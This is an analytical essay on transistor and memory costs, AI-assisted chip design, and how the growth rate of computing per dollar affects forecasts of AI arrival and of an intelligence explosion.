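The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a wafer (a disc of silicon) divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new generation doubles both the number of transistors and the cost of processing, each transistor costs the same as before. For decades processing costs rose much more slowly than transistor density, and successive generations cut the cost of making a transistor by 20 to 30% a year, a 9- to 35-fold reduction per decade.

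Some evidence suggests that the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation, which TSMC began to mass-produce around 2012. Milind Shah of Google told an industry conference in 2023 that the cost had stayed flat in each generation since. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* adds that the cost of 100 million gates had risen in his figures.

Shah's statement confirmed a 2014 prediction by Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips. Or-Bach gains if people believe that shrinking transistors no longer pays. Google has no such obvious interest, and it knows what manufacturers charge because it designs its own AI chips.

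The case against a stall is that the early evidence for one was thin. In a talk given on the fiftieth anniversary of Moore's law, and reported by the chip-design software company Cadence, Greg Yeric of ARM Research pointed out that all the graphs of rising transistor costs came from one report by the consultancy IBS, which had used a model because manufacturers publish so little. Intel maintained that its own costs were still on track, but it kept its wafer costs secret.

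Yeric's criticism applies to Shah's later figures only if they come from the same model. If Shah used the prices that Google pays, the figures also include the manufacturer's profit. Such prices matter most to a buyer, but they can stay flat even when the manufacturer's costs fall.

A stall would also fit the slowdown in GPUs' computing per dollar that Coyle and Hampton found after 2015. Cheaper transistors had presumably contributed to the earlier growth. If transistors now cost the same in every generation, a chip with twice as many costs about twice as much, and computing per dollar rises only when each transistor does more arithmetic. Number formats and matrix units provide gains of this kind, so growth could pick up again with the Blackwell chips even if transistors had not become any cheaper.

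### More researchers for every doubling

Each doubling of transistor density has also taken more research than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the increase by treating growth as a product:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity.

Under Moore's law, transistor density has doubled about every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year on a logarithmic scale. To estimate the number of researchers, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of semiconductor companies and their equipment suppliers, then divided the total by the wages of highly skilled workers to remove the effect of rising salaries. The estimated number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate of density stayed about the same. Research productivity must therefore have fallen to an eighteenth of its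 earlier level.

Some of the spending went on goals other than density, such as lower power use, so an 18-fold increase may be too high for density alone. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the interpretation. Chips had become more than 30 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and each new doubling added as much density as all the earlier ones combined. *Must-Read* therefore finds it unsurprising that the latest doubling took far more people, and holds that exponential growth was never the natural expectation. This objection does not affect the measurement, so anyone who forecasts continued doubling still has to explain where the extra researchers will come from.

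The figures also give a rough estimate of how many researchers faster growth would require. Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the one before. If computing per dollar behaves like density, doubling it every 8.6 months instead of every 24 would immediately require 2.8 times as many researchers. After fourteen doublings, or about a decade, the number needed to keep up that pace would have risen another 6.6-fold. The industry would then need about 18 times as many researchers as a two-year doubling requires today, an increase that previously took over forty years.

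### AI as a chip designer

AI might supply the missing research, and it already does some of it, mostly in circuit design. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes a system that learns to arrange the parts of a chip by practising on earlier designs. Google has used it to lay out more of each new generation of its TPUs. John (2026), in *Rethinking Chip Design with AI That Can "See"*, reports on VeoPlace, which uses images of a layout to suggest better positions for the components. It produced better layouts than several leading methods, though its developers built it to support engineers rather than replace them.

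More recent systems redesign the circuits themselves. OpenAI began using its GPT-4o model on the Jalapeño chip in early 2025. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片"大脑"* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model's changes reduced the circuit area of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and of its matrix unit by about 10%. One redesigned multiplier was 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

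OpenAI and AMD then tried the same approach on important parts of AMD's next flagship GPU, which engineers had already optimised heavily. The models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture. OpenAI has also used its models to improve open-source processor cores and to design one from a written specification.

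A 14% gain equals less than two months of growth at 16,000-fold per decade. The speed of the work is more impressive, since progress that would normally have taken about a year took less than five months, about 2.4 times as fast. If every part of chip development sped up that much, Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years would shrink to 8.5 months, almost exactly what the claim implies.

But design is only part of the process, and Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to processors. Suppose that half of each doubling time goes into design and the other half into manufacturing processes, equipment and factories. Making design 2.4 times as fast shortens the doubling time from 20.4 months to 14.4, which gives growth of about 320-fold per decade. If AI finished the design work instantly, the doubling time would be 10.2 months and growth about 3,500-fold. To reach 16,000-fold, AI would also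 have to speed up the other half, which includes constructing buildings and waiting for wafers to pass through hundreds of steps.

OpenAI's own chip shows how much faster the design stage can become. It went from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Jon Peddie Research's *OpenAI's Jalapeño update* puts this at about 16 months, possibly because it counts from an earlier date, and still calls it unusually fast for a company's first chip.

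AI can also make programs run faster on a finished chip. On Jalapeño, AI-written programs for some parts of one language model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Such gains bring a chip closer to its peak speed but don't raise that peak.

AI systems cannot yet do the whole job of designing a chip. In October 2026, Nvidia and ChipAgents, a start-up that automates chip design, released a deliberately difficult test of this work. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. Models are improving quickly, so this score may soon be beaten. Over the next few years, AI could plausibly offset the fall in research productivity and perhaps raise the growth rate somewhat. Reaching 16,000-fold per decade would require a comparable speed-up in manufacturing,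 but the examples so far are all from design and programming.

### Profit margins

Savings in design or manufacturing help buyers only if suppliers pass them on. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives a gross margin of 67.7%, so about 32 cents of each dollar of sales went on making the chips. The margin had risen by 1.5 percentage points in three months, which the company attributed mainly to lower costs and fuller factories. If its prices did not change, its cost per chip fell by about 4% and buyers received none of the saving. TSMC also expects higher margins once it has written off the cost of its 3-nanometre plants, in late 2026.

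Margins multiply along the supply chain. Suppose that a piece of silicon costs TSMC $100 to make. At a margin of 67.7%, TSMC sells it for $310. If the chip's designer then takes a margin of 80%, the low end of what reports suggested for Nvidia's H100, the buyer pays $1,550, or more than 15 times the cost of making the silicon. (A real AI chip also contains memory and packaging, so its price is a smaller multiple of its manufacturing cost.)

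If both companies in this example sold at cost, computing per dollar would jump 15-fold once, which equals less than three years of growth at the claimed rate, but the companies would have nothing left to pay for research. A constant margin, however high, does not affect the growth rate. Computing per dollar grows more slowly than the technology improves while margins are rising, and faster while they are falling.

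### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory prices can rise when demand grows much faster than supply. AI data centres need large amounts of DRAM, the working memory of computers, and NAND, the flash memory that stores data. By late 2025, their demand had exceeded production, and DRAM prices were rising sharply.

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports estimates by the research firm Counterpoint for the third quarter of 2026. DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion, about 4.7 times its level a year earlier, while shipments had risen only about 4%, so the average price rose about 4.5-fold. This increase, during a year of shortage, reversed more than three years of progress at DRAM's long-run rate of 86-fold per decade.

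Other buyers of memory have had to pay more or go without. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the December 2026 forecast of IDC, a market research firm. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. It expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. It also expects PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027.

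AI demand does not explain all of this. In May, IDC (2026) noted that the US-Iran war had raised oil and transport costs for phone makers, though it still considered the memory shortage the main cause.

The effect on computing per dollar depends on how much of a computer's price is memory. Suppose that memory made up 10% of the price before the shortage. A 4.5-fold rise in the price of memory would then make the computer 35% more expensive. If computing per dollar would otherwise have grown at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, it would rise by only about 10% that year. If memory had made up 15% of the price, computing per dollar would fall slightly.

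### How spending affects prices

Companies can buy more computing even while its price rises, so growth in the total doesn't show that computing is getting cheaper. Suppose they double their spending in a year when manufacturers can raise output by only 30%. They get 30% more computing but pay 54% more per unit, so computing per dollar falls by 35%.

The effect has been milder for AI chips than for memory, since computing per dollar kept rising while spending grew about 1.7-fold a year. Computing per dollar might have risen faster without the surge in demand, because Nvidia might have had to cut the H100's price more than it did.

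Over a longer period, heavy spending can bring prices down by paying for new factories and research. If Wright's law holds, higher production also lowers costs through experience. One sign of this is a higher yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a manufacturer raises its yield from 60% to 80%, each working chip costs a quarter less. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that yields of TSMC's 2-nanometre process have improved faster than those of its 3-nanometre process did, although the newer transistors are more complex. Five factories are due to begin ramping up 2-nanometre production in 2026, more than TSMC has ever attempted at once. Larger volumes may have helped by giving engineers more wafers to learn from, but TSMC could also have improved its methods for other reasons.

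Higher prices come before new supply because factories take years to build. IDC expects memory supply to stay tight through 2027 and to ease only in the second half of 2028. New capacity will probably go to AI and servers before phones and PCs. If demand for AI is still growing as fast then as it is now, the new factories may do little to lower prices. If demand growth slows, manufacturers will have more capacity than orders, and computing per dollar could rise quickly for a few years even without advances in technology.

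## What the growth rate does to forecasts of AI

Many forecasts of AI derive a date from the price of computing, so the date depends on the growth rate of price-performance. Replacing a measured rate with 16,000-fold per decade can move that date by decades.

### From hardware cost to a date

The argument has four steps:

- A task, such as matching the human brain, needs a certain amount of computing power.
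- Computing per dollar grows at a known rate.
- The task therefore becomes affordable on a date that anyone can calculate.
- Capable AI follows soon after that date.

If the task needs *S* times as much computing as a budget buys today, and price-performance grows by a factor of *G* per decade, the wait in years is

10 × log *S* ÷ log *G*.

Suppose a company has $300,000, enough for ten H100s, which together perform about 10¹⁶ operations per second. It wants to run a program that needs 10²² operations per second, a million times as many.

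| Growth per decade | Wait for the program | Extra wait if it needs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000-fold | 14 years | 2.4 years |
| 100-fold | 30 years | 5 years |
| 54-fold | 35 years | 5.8 years |
| 16-fold | 50 years | 8.3 years |

If the company started waiting in 2026, it could run its program in 2040 at the claimed rate, but not until 2076 at the slowest rate in the table. A budget of $300 million would reduce the shortfall to a thousandfold and halve every wait.

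Faster growth also makes errors in estimating the brain's computing power matter less. These estimates often differ by a factor of a thousand, which moves the forecast date by 7 years at the claimed rate, 17 years at 54-fold per decade, and 25 years at 16-fold.

### Two forecasts from 1998

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) bases its estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

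Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once this hardware cost about $1,000. He expected that to happen in the 2020s, with computing power at a given price doubling every year. AI programs in 1998 typically ran at about 500 million instructions per second, 200,000 times too few. Yearly doubling would have closed that gap by about 2016, so his forecast had some margin. Growth of 16,000-fold per decade would have closed it by about 2011, and growth of 54-fold per decade by about 2029.

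Moravec's hardware forecast has held up fairly well. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, estimates that a Blackwell chip and its share of the surrounding system cost about $55,000, for 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At that price, $1,000 buys 4.5 × 10¹³ operations per second, about half of Moravec's figure, and shorter number formats would raise the total above 10¹⁴. This count is generous because Moravec had general-purpose instructions in mind, and AI chips reach these speeds only on matrix arithmetic.

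The last step in Moravec's argument, that capable AI follows affordable hardware, relied on the history of the field. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but AI programs were stuck at around a million instructions per second because researchers could afford only cheaper and cheaper machines. The computing power available to AI programs then began to double every year, and they could soon read text and recognise speech.

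The economist Robin Hanson asked which computers were supposed to drive progress. If it was the typical researcher's machine, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. He also noted that chess, vision and speech, where progress had followed hardware, were the fields many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need so much computing. Researchers in other areas of AI thought they lacked knowledge rather than speed. Moravec replied that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have gained them about seven years, but that the political reaction would probably have cut funding by 90%.

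Something like Hanson's experiment has since taken place, with more funding instead of less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of one frontier training run at about $500 million. Moravec had doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people were so plentiful. But he also pointed out that developers can train a program once and copy it to any number of machines, which is why such spending can pay off. Developers therefore did not have to wait for $1,000 hardware to build capable AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days.

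The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar forecast for superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as a lower bound for matching the brain. For an upper bound, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second.

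Bostrom considered doubling times of 12 and 18 months, and noted that the shorter one would mean a thousandfold gain in ten years. With these doubling times, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. At the claimed growth rate of 16,000-fold per decade, they would have reached the upper bound in 2009.

These dates were for the world's fastest machines, which also improve when governments spend more on them. In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom wrote that what matters is how much computing a fixed sum, such as $100 million, can buy. At the prices in *Slowdown After 2028*, $100 million buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second. That is 45 times his upper bound, so the hardware is available by this measure too.

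The software did not follow on schedule. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower bound in 2005, and Bostrom observed that year that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He had guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012. He had also written that backpropagation, which trains neural networks by passing errors backwards through them, worked for smallish networks but scaled poorly. Developers now use it to train the largest models. Bostrom's overall forecast is still open, since in 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

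### Forecasts that allow for uncertainty

Later forecasters replaced single estimates with ranges. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) estimated when someone could simulate an entire human brain in detail. His program generated 100,000 possible futures, varying the requirements, the budget (from $1 million to $1 billion) and the growth path of computing per dollar. In each future, emulation arrived only when hardware, brain scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

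Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves to past data instead of assuming a constant growth rate, so growth slowed as it approached a ceiling. The median arrival date for brain emulation was 2064, with a 2.4% chance of arrival before 2040. Hardware was the last obstacle in 56% of the futures where emulation arrived. In the rest, faster growth in computing would not have brought emulation sooner.

When Sandberg fitted a plain exponential instead of S-curves, the median forecast moved to 2115. The exponential has no ceiling, but it gave a later date because it followed the slow long-run trend, while the S-curves captured the faster growth of recent years. It is too early to judge the model by its results, since even its optimistic scenarios mostly fall after 2040.

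The most influential forecast of this kind was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra used biological comparisons to estimate the computing needed to train a transformative AI, one that would profoundly change the economy. She then forecast hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when a developer could afford it. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

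*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares Cotra's assumptions with forecasts made in a 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The table converts the doubling and halving times into growth per decade.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 16-fold | 5.4-fold |
| Spending on the largest training run | 16-fold | 2.3-fold |
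| Algorithmic efficiency | 7- to 32-fold | 76-fold |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050, later 2040 | about 2090 |

The date of 2090 comes from putting the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model and was not their own forecast. They gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model with their inputs gave about 35%. Their figure for algorithms is also hard to compare with Cotra's because the tournament asked only about image recognition.

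Cotra's inputs have proved more accurate than the superforecasters'. Hadshar reports that by 2023 both estimates of current computing per dollar were wrong, but Cotra's was closer. The superforecasters' estimate of $35 million for the largest training run was too low before 2024 began. Cotra's estimate of $1 billion was about twice the cost given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) judges the Bio Anchors report's premises impressively correct but its forecast date twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) says the dates now under discussion range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

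Algorithms are probably a large part of the explanation. Cotra assumed that the training compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three and a half years, though she said she had spent very little time on that forecast. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls sixfold a year, so it halves in less than five months.

### What the brain can tell a forecaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to using the brain's computing power to predict when AI will arrive. In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how well people understand how to build AI, and how much computing AI needs at each level of understanding. Forecasters can graph only the first. The brain shows how much computing evolution's design uses, but engineers will build something different.

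Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from the brain's computing power to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI from when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that brains and computers use operations as differently as they use energy. This objection does not apply to Sandberg's model, because an emulation copies the brain itself.

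A defender of the brain comparison can reply that evolution had no foresight. If blind trial and error produced intelligence with a certain amount of computing, competent engineers with the same amount should soon be able to do the same. Yudkowsky answers that, by this reasoning, computers should have matched the vision and agility of spiders once they had a spider's computing power.

The history of large language models supports him on this point. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That would have taken more than 6,000 years on a machine with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second, and about six years on one at Bostrom's upper bound. Machines as fast as the brain existed long before anyone could afford to train a model like GPT-4 on them. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, but OpenAI's system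 was about 70 times as powerful as those machines.

Cotra's report avoids this mistake by estimating the cost of training. Its defenders can also point out that it correctly predicted that more computing would produce more capable AI. But *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method still stands, because the training requirement was the hard part of the forecast and Cotra got it seriously wrong. It adds that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised her model but replaced the biological estimates with his own. Kokotajlo's approach seems right. Multiplying budgets, prices and algorithmic efficiency is a sound way to forecast the supply of computing, but forecasters can't tell from the brain how much AI will need.

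### Larger budgets and better algorithms

The simple argument assumes that the budget and the computing requirement stay fixed. In practice, budgets have grown and requirements have fallen, so capable models arrived much sooner than price-performance alone would have allowed.

GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. In 2022, OpenAI spent far more to train GPT-4, which took about 200 times as many operations. On a fixed budget, with computing per dollar growing 54-fold per decade, that increase would have taken 13 years, until 2033. At the slower rate for GPUs between 2006 and 2021, it would have taken until about 2039.

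The next table applies recent growth rates to a millionfold shortfall in training compute.

| What grows | Growth per year | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, as measured | 1.49-fold | 35 years |
| Price-performance, as claimed | 2.63-fold | 14 years |
| Training compute, including higher spending | 5-fold | 8.6 years |
| Training compute and algorithmic efficiency | 30-fold | 4.1 years |

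The claimed rate far overstates hardware progress, but a forecaster who relied on it alone would still have been too pessimistic about AI in recent years, because it leaves out growth in spending and improvements in algorithms. Adding those to the claimed rate would have made the forecast too optimistic.

The last row is the least certain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, based on the models that reached each level with the least compute. An older estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was threefold a year. Both estimates are for matching an existing ability, and the compute needed to reach a new one may not fall at the same rate.

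Falling computing requirements also matter to governments that want to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. After Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used under 10²⁶ operations, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that developers with smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to build dangerous systems. Vladimir Nesov, a regular writer on AI computing, replied that the disclosure covered only most of the models and that the largest may have used more. If so, the problem is less immediate, but better algorithms would still reduce the computing needed to build such systems each year.

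### When spending stops growing

Higher spending can outpace hardware only while companies can keep raising it. *Slowdown After 2028* works out what would happen afterwards. Its figures are for the systems on which companies train their largest models:

| Year | System | 16-bit operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
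| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 (projected) | newer chips | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

Computing power in this series grows about 3.55-fold a year, while computing power per dollar grows 1.4-fold. If spending kept rising at the same pace, a 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which is out of reach, according to the post, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Without further increases in spending, growth would fall to 1.4-fold a year. After the 2,000-fold rise between 2022 and 2028, another rise of that size would then take 22 years, until about 2050.

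The claimed rate would almost remove this slowdown. At 16,000-fold per decade, a 2,000-fold rise takes less than eight years on a constant budget, compared with six years while spending was growing. At Epoch AI's recent estimate of 49% a year, the same rise takes 19 years on a constant budget.

Commenters on the post expected a milder slowdown. One thought that competition would force chip makers to cut their margins. The reply was that avoidable margins make up at most 60% of a system's cost, so removing them would shorten the 22-year wait by less than three years. Another estimated growth of 1.56-fold a year from better chips and larger production, which would shorten the wait to about 17 years. A third expected progress in AI to slow visibly only in 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to make full use of the computing they already have.

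The post also doubted that other methods would make up for slower growth in computing. A 2028 model might need 1,400 trillion tokens of text, far more than exists, and training models to reason might mostly bring out abilities they already had. The doubt about reasoning looks weaker now. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

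Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how slower growth in computing would affect ability. They measured ability by the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. This had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They assumed that task length depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*, and that

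d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*,

where *E* is the computing that researchers use for experiments, *λ* is the effect of more experiments, and *β* reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. In the long run, *A* then grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experiments take constant shares of a company's computing, both sources of progress slow in proportion when the total slows. Halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of task length.

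Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the existing trend. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. To test part of their forecasting model, they compared Llama and Qwen models of different sizes and found that task length rose with training compute roughly as the forecast requires. But they tested only two families of models, and the gains levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

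In OpenAI's data, computing and task length grew at nearly the same rate. The model therefore implies that if budgets stopped growing, task length would double about every 20 months at the measured growth in price-performance. At the claimed rate, it would double every 8.6 months, only slightly slower than before.

### Hardware limits and an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that such growth is unlikely to continue for long. Much of his evidence comes from hardware, including falling research productivity in chip making, the near-atomic size of transistors and the problem of heat. Mines, factories and power stations would take time to build even if AI sped up most of the work, and by Amdahl's law these slow steps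 would limit the overall gain.

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing brought at best linear gains. If ability rises with the logarithm of computing, AI would improve about 2.4 times as fast with growth of 16,000-fold per decade as with growth of 54-fold, but the improvement would be linear in both cases.

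Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially. The length of tasks that AI can complete is now a good candidate, though it covers mainly software work. That length grew no faster than computing power did, so it is an answer to his point about linear gains, but it doesn't show that progress would accelerate by itself.

A more direct reply is that an explosion may not need new hardware. Chan and colleagues argue that AI systems could improve the software that runs on existing chips and use each improvement almost at once. Progress would accelerate if *r*, the returns to research effort, were above 1, because the AI workforce would then grow faster than new ideas became harder to find. If *r* were below 1, progress would fade. Estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the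 research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

This weakens Thorstad's argument from falling research productivity, because *r* already takes that fall into account. However, the estimates rely on limited data, and hardware could still limit progress, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that an explosion is possible on a fixed stock of chips if extra thinking can easily replace experiments. Otherwise, each discovery would have to make later ones so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would have set off an explosion.

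Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, but small experiments may miss methods that work only at the largest scale. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the hardware limits Thorstad describes will also limit software progress, and the pace of AI research will depend on how quickly computing becomes cheaper.
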